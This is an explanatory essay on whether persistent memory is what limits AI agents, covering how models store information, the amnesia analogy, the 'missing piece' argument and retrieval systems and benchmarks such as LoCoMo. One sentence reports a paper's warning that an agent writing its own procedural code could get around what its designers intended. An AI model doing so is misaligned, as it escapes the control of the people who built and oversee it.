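# Is Persistent Memory What AI Agents Are Missing?

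## How AI models remember and forget

Persistent memory is information that an AI system keeps from one session and can use in later ones. A session is one continuous run of a model, such as a single chat or an afternoon's work on a piece of software. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no persistent memory by themselves. They stop learning when training ends, and whatever a user types afterwards is lost at the end of the session unless other software saves it. This matters more now that companies use the models as agents, which pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or an accounting program. Employees need to remember their clients from one day to the next, and some people think forgetting is the main thing that keeps capable models from doing an employee's job. Judging that claim requires knowing where these systems keep information and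 how they lose it.

### One fact, two sessions

Suppose an American firm uses an agent to prepare its bills, and the bookkeeper types that a Dutch client wants its invoices in euros. The firm's software sends this sentence to the model as tokens, the units in which models read and write text (on average somewhat shorter than an English word). The model replies but retains nothing from the exchange. It seems to remember the client's preference only because the software resends the whole conversation, with the new message at the end, each time the bookkeeper writes.

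Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude models, describes the interface as stateless and tells them to send the full conversation history with each request. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses the same word. Programmers can even insert replies that Claude never gave, and the model has no record to check them against.

On Tuesday the bookkeeper opens a new session and asks for the studio's March invoice. The software starts a new transcript, which doesn't include Monday's sentence about euros. Monday's conversation didn't change the model, so the model never stored that fact either. The invoice therefore comes out in dollars, the template's default currency.

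Providers can store the transcript for the programmer. Anthropic is testing threads that expire five minutes after the last request. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, and can keep whole conversations longer if the programmer sets that up. But the transcript is stored outside the model, and OpenAI still bills every earlier token in a chain of responses as new input.

### Weights, context window and outside store

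An AI agent can keep information in its weights, its context window or an outside store. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey that compares memory in brains and in agents, calls these parametric memory, working memory and explicit external memory.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts using enormous amounts of text. The model uses them for every token it produces, so it can state that the Netherlands uses the euro without looking it up or being told. What the weights hold lasts as long as that version of the model stays in service. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes further training of an agent's model as a costly way to learn, and storing text as cheaper and quicker. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) contrasts the weights with stored text, which people can see and edit. A bookkeeper can't open the weights and correct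 a client's currency, for example. The weights normally stay fixed after release, though some researchers are working on models that train during use.

The context window is the text a model can take into account at once, including its own replies, the documents it opens and the results its tools return. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory and gives its size as a million tokens for the company's current models, enough for several long novels. Its contents last no longer than the session. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software must drop the older part or replace it with a summary, a step called compaction.

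An agent sends its transcript again at every step, so text in the window costs money for as long as it stays there. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for the company's most capable public model, lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, or 20 cents for text that the provider has recently processed. Recall also gets worse as the window fills. A bigger window wouldn't help the bookkeeper on Tuesday, because, as *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out, it enlarges working memory without providing any storage across sessions.

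An outside store is anything that keeps data after the session and lets software copy text back into the context window, such as a database, old transcripts or a folder of notes. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model asks to create a file with certain text in it, and the programmer's application does so. In the documentation's example, a user asks the model to remember that a customer, Acme Corp, prefers email follow-ups. In a later session, the model asks for a list of its files and opens the ones that look relevant, which adds their text to the context window. Anthropic includes a standing instruction to check the memory folder before doing anything else, with a warning that progress not recorded there may be lost. The version for ordinary users is similar. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, the assistant adds topics to short files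 during a chat, and the user can read, correct or delete them.

A note in an outside store lasts until someone removes it, which may be long after it has stopped being true. Storing it takes almost no resources, but reading it takes an extra step and fills part of the context window. Once the store is too big to list, the software has to search it, often by comparing numerical representations of meaning. The store can affect the model only through the context window, so if the software doesn't load the file, the studio gets its bill in dollars.

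### Episodic, semantic and procedural memory

Psychologists usually sort memory by content rather than location. Duff, Covington and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, trace two of the standard terms, episodic and semantic memory, to Endel Tulving. Episodic memory concerns dated events and how they relate in time and place. Semantic memory is organized knowledge of words, meanings and facts. Procedural memory covers skills and habits. A bookkeeper uses episodic memory when she recalls the phone call in March, when the studio sent back a bill in dollars. Her knowledge that the studio pays in euros is semantic, even if she has forgotten how she learned it. Her ease with the month-end billing is procedural. Tulving wrote that he described episodic and semantic memory as two stores mainly for convenience.

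Sumers and colleagues applied the scheme to agents, and much later work follows them. In their version, working memory is the information the agent is using for its current decision, and the software builds the model's input from it. Episodic memory is the record of earlier decisions and their results. Semantic memory is knowledge about the world and about the agent itself. In one of their examples, a system reviews its failed attempts at household tasks and saves conclusions such as "there is no dishwasher in kitchen". Procedural memory consists of the know-how implicit in the model's weights and the explicit procedures in the agent's code.

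For the billing agent, Monday's transcript on disk would be episodic memory, and a line reading "studio: invoices in euros" would be semantic memory. The script that fills in the invoice template would be explicit procedural memory, while the ability to draft a polite covering letter comes from the weights. Sumers and colleagues warn that letting an agent write to its own procedural memory is much riskier than letting it save facts or episodes, since it can introduce bugs or get around what its designers intended. A faulty script would spoil every client's invoices, whereas a wrong line about the studio would affect only that client.

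Not everyone classifies memory this way. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) treats the weights as semantic memory and reserves "procedural" for skills, which are saved routines that an agent can reuse. Both choices are defensible because the weights hold facts and know-how without separating them. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) notes that research on consolidation, the process by which memories stabilize, suggests that the types of human memory also interact and gradually turn into one another. Similarly, an office might condense three records of returned dollar invoices into one rule about invoicing in euros, which somebody eventually adds to the script. It is safest to use the labels for what a memory contains and to state separately where it is stored.

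### The comparison with amnesia

Writers often compare forgetful models to people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new long-term memories but keep older ones. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from Google, makes the comparison explicitly, and *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) borrows it from that paper. The best-known patient was Henry Molaison, called H.M. in the scientific literature. In 1953 a surgeon treated his epilepsy by removing parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards Molaison could retain new information for about 30 seconds but could not turn it into long-term memory, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*

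Molaison still had his vocabulary, could hold a conversation and recalled his early life, but he struggled to learn new facts. In one experiment that Duff and colleagues describe, researchers tried to teach him eight rare words, including "quotidian" and "manumit". Healthy participants needed about seven rounds on average. Molaison had learned none of the words after 20 rounds, when the researchers gave up. Yet a later test showed that he had learned a little about people who became famous after his operation, though he might recognize a name without knowing whether it belonged to a man or a woman. Other patients with similar damage also learn a little, slowly and rigidly. They do best when they can build on what they already know, and worst with arbitrary new pairings, such as a client and their preferred currency.

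With practice over three days, Molaison also got better at tracing a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, though each day he had no memory of having tried it before. Textbooks treat this as proof that skill and factual knowledge are separate. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, object that the experimenters explained the task to him afresh every time. In later studies, patients like him could not perform such tasks unless someone gave them instructions each day. Stanley and Krakauer argue that real skill requires both growing knowledge of what to do and the precision that comes from doing it.

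Molaison's memory resembles a model's in its basic layout. Both have a large store of old knowledge and a limited short-term memory, and little or nothing passes from short-term memory into that store. Behrouz and colleagues write that what a model reads in its context never affects the weights that hold its long-term knowledge. But a model can work with a million tokens, whereas Molaison could hold new information for only half a minute. Yet he did retain some of what he experienced, as his hand grew steadier and he learned a few famous names. A model with fixed weights keeps nothing from use, so without outside help it handles its thousandth invoice exactly as it handled its first.

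Stanley and Krakauer's point about instructions suggests a better parallel for an agent that keeps notes. Molaison retained what he had practiced but needed the explanation again each morning, whereas the agent keeps the explanation in a file it can read in seconds but gets no practice. The value of this kind of memory depends heavily on how far written notes can replace practice, which is an empirical question.

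### Storing, finding and acting

Suppose the firm now gives its agent an outside store, and the studio's next invoice still arrives in dollars. The agent may have failed to store the preference, either by saving nothing or by saving something useless like "client has billing preferences". It may have stored the right line but failed to find it, so the line never reached the context window. Or the line may have been in the window, but the agent failed to act on it and used the template's default. An engineer with the logs can usually tell which failure occurred, and this is worth checking because better search will not help an agent that never saved the preference.

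Real failures can be harder to classify. *MemFail* (2026), a stress test for memory systems, includes a person named Amara who writes a postcard to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The question was whether she would write one from a resort far away. The system retrieved two notes, one about her postcard collection and one saying that she writes on "certain visits to places", and the model answered "maybe" when the correct answer was no. *MemFail* classes this as a retrieval failure because the store held enough information to recover the hometown condition. But at some point the system had also turned "hometown" into "certain visits to places", so the error seems to come partly from the note-taking.

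In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) tried to measure how often an agent fails to retrieve the information it needs and how often it fails to use what it retrieves. They tested a system built on a small model, GPT-5-mini, with 1,540 questions about ten long conversations, combining three ways of storing the conversations with three ways of searching them. Depending on the combination, the system failed to retrieve enough information on 11 to 46 percent of the questions. The model received relevant information and still answered incorrectly on only 4 to 8 percent.

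These results come from one model on one benchmark, with other models as judges. The larger figure also combines the effects of search and storage, because it includes cases where the store never held the necessary detail. The accuracy scores help separate the two. Changing the search method while keeping storage constant moved accuracy by 11 to 28 points, while changing storage with search held constant moved it by 8 to 13 (the paper's text gives 3 to 8, but its own table does not support that range). Search mattered more in this test, but storage clearly mattered too.

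Ordinary tasks often don't indicate what an agent should look for in memory, as a question would. If a user says "Bill the studio for March," the agent has to look for a currency preference even though the request doesn't mention currency. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) tests this by having agents fill in the details of an action from earlier conversations. Even with the strongest memory systems, the most common error was failing to find the needed evidence. But as the systems got better, a growing share of the errors came from agents that had retrieved the right evidence and did not use it.

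## The argument that memory is the missing piece

An invoice in the wrong currency costs the bookkeeper a few minutes. But she has to correct it again next month, and the agent also forgets every other client's discounts, contacts and habits. If she must explain all this in each session, she may find it quicker to do the billing herself. The missing-piece argument generalizes from cases like hers. It holds that usefulness stays low while one necessary ability is absent and jumps when it arrives, and that for today's agents the absent ability is memory. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

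1. To do a worker's job, an agent needs several abilities at once, and one of them is keeping what it learns about the job from session to session.
2. Other strengths cannot make up for a lack of memory, because somebody then has to supply the context each time, which eats up much of the time the agent saves.
3. Current models already have the other abilities the job requires.
4. Memory will go from inadequate to adequate in a short time.
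5. Therefore usefulness will stay low until memory arrives, and then it will jump.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If models also lack good judgment, that will still limit them after their memory is fixed. And if memory improves gradually, their usefulness may too. The argument's best-known advocates mostly defend the first two premises, and some reject one of the others.

### Uneven skills and unhobbling

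The general form of the argument had appeared by 2018, when the research project AI Impacts published the page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. It examines whether progress is likely to leap ahead of its past trend around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities. One argument it considers, called "uneven skills", is that a machine needs some minimum of every relevant ability to replace a person at a task, and by the time its weakest ability reaches that minimum, its others will be far above it. For example, self-driving cars might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough for general use, so bicycle safety could leap when they become common.

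AI Impacts did not find this convincing. One kind of process often replaces another, but large leaps are rare. The project had verified only about five cases in which a single advance was worth more than roughly ten years of earlier progress. A machine also doesn't usually have to replace a person all at once. Drivers already let computers navigate for them, so self-driving cars won't bring a leap in navigation. AI Impacts admits that this reply doesn't cover every ability. For example, a human driver can't use the speed of a computer that is fast but can't drive safely.

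Memory falls somewhere between navigation and speed. The bookkeeper can make up for the agent's lack of memory by telling it what it needs to know, but this takes her time. If a briefing takes one minute, the agent is already useful and better memory will add little, but if it takes an hour, she will probably not use the agent at all.

AI Impacts also discusses "payoff thresholds", where steady technical progress produces a sudden change in value, as when gradual improvements to a boat finally let it reach the next island. It replies that people who see a valuable threshold will spend heavily to cross it early, until the cost offsets much of the gain. Firms that lose time to forgetful agents likewise have good reason to write handbooks for them, paste in old corrections and buy crude memory software, all of which capture some of the gain in advance. AI Impacts acknowledges that its reply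 is theoretical and that it doesn't know how well the evidence supports it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a more hopeful version of this argument in his essay "Situational Awareness". An abstract for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024) event lists three sources of AI progress: more computing power, more efficient algorithms and "unhobbling" gains, which turn a chatbot into an agent. Unhobbling means removing a handicap that keeps a model from using intelligence it already has. Aschenbrenner likened GPT-4 to a smart new hire who had arrived five minutes ago, and proposed onboarding models by loading the relevant documents into their context windows. But he listed other handicaps too, such as having no time to think and being unable to use a computer as people do. On his account, memory is one of several missing pieces, and removing the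 handicaps one after another could look like steady progress.

### A score of zero

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how far AI models are from AGI, which it defines as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10 points out of 100. The abilities are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which classifies human abilities using a century of statistical work on test results. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. It was the only ability on which GPT-5 scored zero.

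The tests of this ability resemble what an office expects of a new colleague. In one, a tester introduces the AI to some fictional people and, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, asks which of them is the botanist. In another, the tester teaches it a procedure for cleaning a certain kind of dataset and asks it to clean one a week later. A third checks whether the AI still follows a user's preferences without a reminder, which the billing agent failed to do. The AI must take every test in a new session, so that its context window doesn't contain the earlier material, and without external tools such as internet search.

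Under these rules, a model with fixed weights can hardly score above zero. The result therefore reflects how such models work and is little evidence of how well a given product remembers. If a note file counts as an external tool, an agent could use its notes to remember to bill the studio in euros every month and still score zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues would regard those notes as a workaround. They use the term "capability contortions" for cases where an AI system uses a strength to cover a weakness and so looks more general than it is. For example, programmers load whole codebases into long context windows to make up for missing long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call this inefficient and expensive, and expect it to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. They also argue that retrieval from an outside store hides two weaknesses: models can't reliably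 access what they learned in training, and they have no lasting, updatable record of their own experience. The paper suggests a module that keeps adjusting the weights instead. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, writes more bluntly that current models use long contexts and retrieval to "fake persistence".

Whether the persistence is fake matters for deciding what counts as general intelligence, but much less for usefulness, since the bookkeeper doesn't care whether the euros came from the weights or from a file. She would care if the workaround broke down over the months. The paper claims that it would, but this is a judgment with no experiment to support it.

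The paper also gives the missing-piece argument less support than GPT-5's zero for memory storage suggests. It compares a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, and it warns that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. But it cautions that its score does not directly predict automation. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, and perfect memory storage would have raised that only to 67. The model would still have lacked 7 of the 10 points for speed and 6 each for working memory, visual processing and the retrieval of stored knowledge. Memory storage was the biggest gap in October 2025, and newer models have probably narrowed some of the others.

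Adding up points may be the wrong approach. Reynolds objects to the equal weights and doubts that a system unable to retain anything new can count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reanalyzes the same scores with, among other measures, a geometric mean, which multiplies scores together so that one very low score drags down the whole result. On the four parts of working memory, GPT-5 scored 100, 50, 25 and 0 percent. The ordinary average is 43.8, but the geometric mean is 1.9 (presumably with a tiny number standing in for the zero). Every part of memory storage scored zero, so any average is also zero. The geometric mean fits the missing-piece argument, but only because it assumes that strengths can't compensate for a missing ability. It is disputed whether real jobs work that way or more like a sum, where strengths can make up for weaknesses.

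### What Patel wants from a video editor

The most influential advocate has been Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. Patel (2025) wrote in June that he had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce the show. He had them tidy transcripts, pick clips and co-write essays, and rated them five out of ten. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first suggestions were bad, but they improved after he rewrote a paragraph himself and told the model what was wrong with its version. The model lost what it had learned when the session ended. Compaction caused similar trouble with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which would sometimes undo an improvement it had worked out with him because the summary left out the reason for it. So he went on paying a person to edit transcripts, although a model could technically do it.

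Patel doubts that better notes would solve this. He imagines a music teacher who sends each saxophone student away after the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the instructions get. Stanley and Krakauer's distinction between knowing what to do and the precision that comes with practice applies here too. A line about euros contains everything the billing agent needs about the studio's currency, but a list of Patel's preferences may capture only part of what a good editor learns in six months. Patel therefore wants more than persistent memory. He calls the missing ability continual learning, which includes getting better with practice.

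The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was less skeptical and thought that well-chosen examples in the context window could already supply much of what is lost. Patel's story gives this some support, because one rewritten paragraph was enough to improve the next suggestion. Patel could save fifty such paragraphs and load them every time.

Patel's June 2025 forecasts followed the missing-piece argument. He thought that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because models that can't build up context can't work as employees. But the Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken had told him that AI would automate such jobs within five years even if progress stalled. Patel expected "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once continual learning worked, partly because copies of one model could pool what each had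 learned in a different job. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the "AI 2027" scenario, replied that his own date was the end of 2028, because AI would be speeding up AI research by then. In the scenario, however, AI gains this ability gradually.

Patel soon came to a similar view of how progress would happen. His June essay had already predicted that labs would release a broken early version first. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he compared continual learning to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. GPT-3 showed how powerful in-context learning could be, and developers have been improving it ever since. He expected continual learning to develop similarly, with human-level learning perhaps another five to ten years away and no runaway lead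 for the first lab to make progress. He also predicted that by 2030 the labs would have made significant headway and would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but would still not have automated all knowledge work. He expected to discover then that other things were missing. This view keeps the claim that memory matters a great deal, but drops the claims that there will be a jump and that nothing else is missing.

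Patel has since changed his timelines more than his view of what models lack. In June 2026 he set out the case that changing a model's weights on the job might be unnecessary, because a large enough context window could hold the six months of experience that a new employee often needs to become productive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published that November, he wrote that he now expects superintelligence by 2030, mainly because he expects AI to automate AI research, which has many measurable goals. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. But eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he maintained that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities, and gave the example that GPT-6 can't be his video editor even though it can solve Millennium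 Prize problems.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with the diagnosis on Patel's podcast, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview with the founders of the start-up Engram, Jessy Lin said that models' usefulness is limited by their grasp of new and changing contexts, not by raw intelligence. Engram works on memory, so she has a commercial interest in this being true.

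### What context is worth to people

If knowing a workplace matters this much, skilled people who have that knowledge should do the same job faster than skilled people who don't. METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, compared two such groups for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It recorded how long the maintainers of one of its own software repositories took to resolve five recent issues, meaning requested fixes or changes. It then gave the same issues to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long.

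AI agents succeeded on these issues roughly as often as METR's other results would predict, if the length of each issue is measured by how long the contractors took. METR suggests that its time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time, may therefore correspond better to the work of someone with little context. If so, a model with a one-hour horizon can be expected to handle an hour of a newcomer's work, which on these five issues would take a maintainer only about 3 to 12 minutes.

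Five issues from one repository are a very small sample, and the contractors may have differed from the maintainers in skill or motivation. More importantly, maintainers have both information and practice, and the comparison can't separate their effects. A newcomer could get some of the maintainers' advantage from a good page of notes, but some comes only from months of working on the code. I would therefore read the factor of 5 to 18 as closer to an upper limit on how much notes can help than to an estimate of it.

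METR's main tests reveal little about whether memory is the missing piece, because METR designed them to need relatively little context. Even so, the people who attempted the tasks spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR rates its tasks on sixteen kinds of "messiness". The average task has 3.2 of them, and none has more than eight. A model could keep improving on such tasks without having to learn how a particular firm likes things done.

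### When the total jumps and when it climbs

Forgetting could make a capable agent useless. Suppose an agent can write a client report that would otherwise take the bookkeeper 60 minutes. Briefing it takes her 50 minutes and checking its work takes 15, so she loses 5 minutes by using it. If memory cut the briefing to 5 minutes, she would save 40 minutes, even though the agent would write no better than before.

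The sudden change depends on two assumptions, that all tasks are alike and that memory arrives at once. An example with 100 tasks can relax both. Handing over a task saves the bookkeeper 60 minutes of work but requires 15 minutes of checking and *b* minutes of briefing. If memory removes a share *m* of the briefing, she gains 45 − *b*(1 − *m*) minutes. If the result is not positive, she does the task herself. In one office, every task needs 50 minutes of briefing. In another, ten tasks need 10 minutes, ten need 20, and so on up to 100.

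| Share of briefing that memory removes | Identical tasks: handed over | Identical tasks: minutes gained | Varied tasks: handed over | Varied tasks: minutes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 40 | 800 |
| 30% | 100 | 1,000 | 60 | 1,230 |
| 60% | 100 | 2,500 | 100 | 2,300 |
| 90% | 100 | 4,000 | 100 | 3,950 |

In the office with identical tasks, the number handed over jumps from none to all 100 as soon as memory removes more than a tenth of the briefing. The time gained rises steadily from zero at that point, because a task that has only just become worth handing over saves almost nothing. Use of an agent can therefore jump while its value rises gradually, which is a reason to be careful with adoption figures. The time gained jumps only if memory improves suddenly, for instance if a single release removes 90 percent of the briefing.

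The varied office is surely the more realistic one. There the agent already saves 800 minutes without any memory, and each improvement makes more tasks worth delegating and saves more time on the earlier ones. The gains grow with each step, but there is no sudden jump. Even a single release that removed 90 percent of the briefing would multiply the total time saved by about five, whereas in the other office it would raise the total from zero.

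Better memory could still make a large difference in work that is useful only if every part is right. Suppose the bookkeeper can leave the monthly run of 20 invoices alone only if the agent gets all of them right, and its chance of recalling what it needs is the same for each invoice and independent of the others. The whole run succeeds 12 percent of the time with 90 percent recall, 36 percent with 95 percent recall, and 82 percent with 99 percent recall. A fairly small improvement in memory turns an agent she has to supervise into one she can mostly leave to work. But a long run is just as sensitive to mistakes unrelated to memory. If the agent botches 5 percent of invoices for other reasons, such as misreading a table, the whole run succeeds only 36 percent of the time even with perfect recall.

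### Reliability, judgment and perception

Many researchers think such other failures matter more. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued this in a reply to Patel in June 2025. He accepted that learning might be the limit for podcast work, but thought something else limited agents on most useful tasks. In autonomous software engineering, he wrote, agents could not match a person given three hours, typically because they were bad at acting as agents or were confused. A three-hour software task doesn't require much memory of earlier work. Agents now handle far longer software tasks, but if anything this supports him, because it shows how much they could improve on work that needs little memory.

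*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) starts from the observation that agents generally succeed less often as tasks get longer. If success decays with a half-life, as the title suggests, an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks will complete only a quarter of its two-hour tasks. Requiring more reliability also shortens the tasks an agent can handle. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, which could do tasks of about 55 minutes half the time, but only 20-minute tasks if it had to succeed 80 percent of the time. An employer who can't accept one failure in two would have to limit the agent to tasks of about 20 minutes, or even shorter ones.

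Forgetting could cause some of these failures, so experiments that rule it out are more telling. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which researchers gave models the knowledge and plan they needed. In models that answer without reasoning first, early errors still made later ones more likely. But when Qwen3 reasoned before answering, its accuracy stayed relatively stable up to the hundredth turn. This kind of reliability may therefore be a missing piece separate from memory, and one that developers have already partly supplied.

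John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, emphasizes judgment. On Patel's podcast, he described a recurring cycle in which a new model amazes people and then starts to seem dull after some use, according to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn. He thinks the cycle may repeat more often than people expect, because models' poor judgment still limits them in research and engineering. The cycle could also reflect a lack of memory, since a colleague who impressed on the first day but had learned nothing by the thirtieth would seem dull too.

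Perception is a third candidate. Hendrycks and colleagues note that weak visual reasoning limits what agents can do in complex digital environments, and a better memory won't help an agent that misreads the screen. Here too the causes can be hard to tell apart, because what looks like weak perception may be unfamiliarity with a particular set of images. In his December 2025 essay, Patel recalls a biologist whose work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table called this a textbook image problem that one could easily train a model to solve. Patel thought that missed the point, because each lab prepares its slides differently and a human worker adapts without needing a training program built for every small task.

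In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner expects AI abilities to stay extremely uneven. If she is right, it's a mistake to look for the last missing piece, because fixing one weakness will leave some other ability as the weakest. Memory could still be the most valuable fix available now, but it wouldn't be enough for a model to do an employee's job.

### Observations that would decide it

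The cleanest test is an ablation, in which the same model does the same sequence of jobs with and without its memory. If the argument is right, memory should help a lot on jobs that depend on a client's or a project's history, and hardly at all on self-contained ones. People should spend less time briefing the agent, without an equal increase in time spent checking its work. An agent with a project's notes should also close most of the gap between METR's contractors and the maintainers. If it closes only a little of the gap, the maintainers' advantage was mostly practice, and note files are the wrong remedy even if Patel's diagnosis is correct.

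The argument would be weaker if a newer model without memory regularly beat an older model with memory on work that depends on history, or if most logged failures happened with the right information already in the context window. A large rise in usefulness before memory had improved much would also be a problem for it, since the argument implies that usefulness will stay low until memory improves.

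A smooth rise in usefulness is harder to interpret. It would refute the prediction of a jump but match Patel's later view, in which memory improves gradually across many different jobs. A sudden rise wouldn't show whether better models or better memory caused it, because companies tend to release the two together.

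## Retrieval from an outside store

Most attempts to give agents a memory start with retrieval, in which software searches an outside store and copies what it finds into the context window. The store can be far larger than the window, and the model does not need retraining. Retrieval would be enough for the billing agent if the search found the line about euros every time an invoice was due. Researchers have measured how often such searches succeed and how much agents gain when they do.

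### Searching by meaning

A search for exact words takes little computation, but an agent that looks up "studio currency" will miss a note that reads "the Amsterdam people pay in euros". Most systems therefore compare meanings. The software splits the stored text into pieces, such as paragraphs or single exchanges from a chat. A small model converts each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together. The software converts each request the same way, finds the closest stored embeddings and puts the matching text in the context window next to the request.

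Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the comparison. The question "Which currency does the studio use?" might become (0.8, 0.6), the note about euros (0.6, 0.8), and a reminder to water the office plants (−0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the question's numbers by those in the same positions in each note and adding the results gives 0.96 for the note about euros and 0 for the reminder, so the software picks the note about euros. This measure is the cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction.

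*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, its name. Earlier systems had already paired language models with searchable text, but mainly to copy out short answers. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words each and had a model write answers using the best-matching pieces. It got 44.5 percent of one standard set of questions exactly right, while a far larger model that relied on its weights alone got at most 36.6 percent. They could also update the system's information by swapping in a different copy of Wikipedia, with no further training.

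Wikipedia is easier to search than an agent's own past because its editors have already decided what is worth writing down and they correct what goes out of date. An agent's store is built from its sessions, so it may hold both the studio's old currency and its new one, along with many unimportant remarks about the logo.

### Early agents with a store

For *Generative Agents* (2023), researchers built simulated characters that kept a running log of everything they observed. The log soon outgrew the context window, and much of it had nothing to do with what a character was doing at the time. The software therefore scored every memory and loaded only the best:

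score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

The recency score shrinks exponentially as a memory ages. A language model rates importance from 1 to 10, and relevance is the memory's cosine similarity to the current situation. The software rescales all three to between 0 and 1. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), the weights (the α terms) are all 1 in the released code, and most retrieval-based memories still use some version of this scheme.

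Suppose the billing agent used it, with recency falling by 10 percent a day, and had room for only one note when the bookkeeper asked for the studio's invoice. The ratings for the two notes compared below are invented but plausible.

| Note | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The studio wants invoices in euros" (21 days old) | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| "Put the new logo on the studio's invoice" (yesterday) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.90 |

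The logo memory scores higher, so the invoice goes out in dollars. Halving the weight on recency would reverse the order, with 1.55 for the euro memory and 1.45 for the logo memory. The characters in *Generative Agents* also wrote more general memories. From time to time, the software had the model write broad questions about recent events, answer them from the log and save the answers. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* describes this idea, that an agent manages its own memory, as the design's lasting contribution.

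MemGPT, which Packer and colleagues introduced the same year, went further in that direction. Its design borrows from computer operating systems, which keep the data in use in fast memory and the rest on disk. The model has tools to save passages to an outside store, search that store, and edit a short block of notes that always stays in the context window. When the window fills up, the software moves older messages out, and the model can retrieve them by searching. Zep, which sells memory software, quotes MemGPT's reported result on an early test of recall as 93.4 percent, against 35.3 percent for a system that kept only a running summary, which suggests that a summary loses a lot of information.

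Auto-GPT, one of the first programs to let a model pursue goals with little supervision, originally worked with several databases that can search embeddings. Its developers later removed four of them, Pinecone, Milvus, Redis and Weaviate. According to the program's documentation, changes to its memory system had made the four incompatible, so their removal doesn't show that searching by meaning failed. The developers left open whether to support them again. A small agent can do without a specialized database, since an ordinary program can compare a few thousand embeddings almost instantly.

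### The quarrel over LoCoMo

Companies that sell memory software usually advertise their scores on LoCoMo, a test introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Language models wrote long conversations between pairs of invented people, each with a personality and a timeline of life events, and human annotators checked the conversations for consistency. The version in common use has ten conversations of about 27 sessions each and 1,540 questions. *AMA* (2026) counts 841 questions that need a single fact from the conversation, 282 that need several facts together, 321 about dates and the order of events, and 96 that also draw on general knowledge. A language model usually judges whether each answer matches the answer key.

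*Mem0* (2025), from the company of the same name, compared the company's product with its rivals' and claimed the best result. Zep, one of those rivals, replied in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* that Mem0 had set up Zep's software wrongly, for example by labeling both speakers as the user. Zep first gave its own figure as 84 percent, according to *LoCoMo*, a page from the competing project Hebb Mind, and has since corrected it to 75 percent. Mem0 answered that Zep had misconfigured Mem0's system.

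Part of Zep's complaint didn't depend on how the products were configured. In Mem0's own results, a model that read the entire conversation did better than any version of Mem0's product. A LoCoMo conversation has only about 16,000 tokens, so there is little reason to search it. Memori Labs, another vendor, published similar results, with 87.5 percent for reading everything and 82 percent for its own product.

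| Source of the figures (percent correct) | Mem0 | Zep | Reading everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mem0*, as quoted by Zep | 68 | 66 | 73 |
| Zep, corrected | – | 75 | – |
| Memori Labs | 62 | 79 | 88 |
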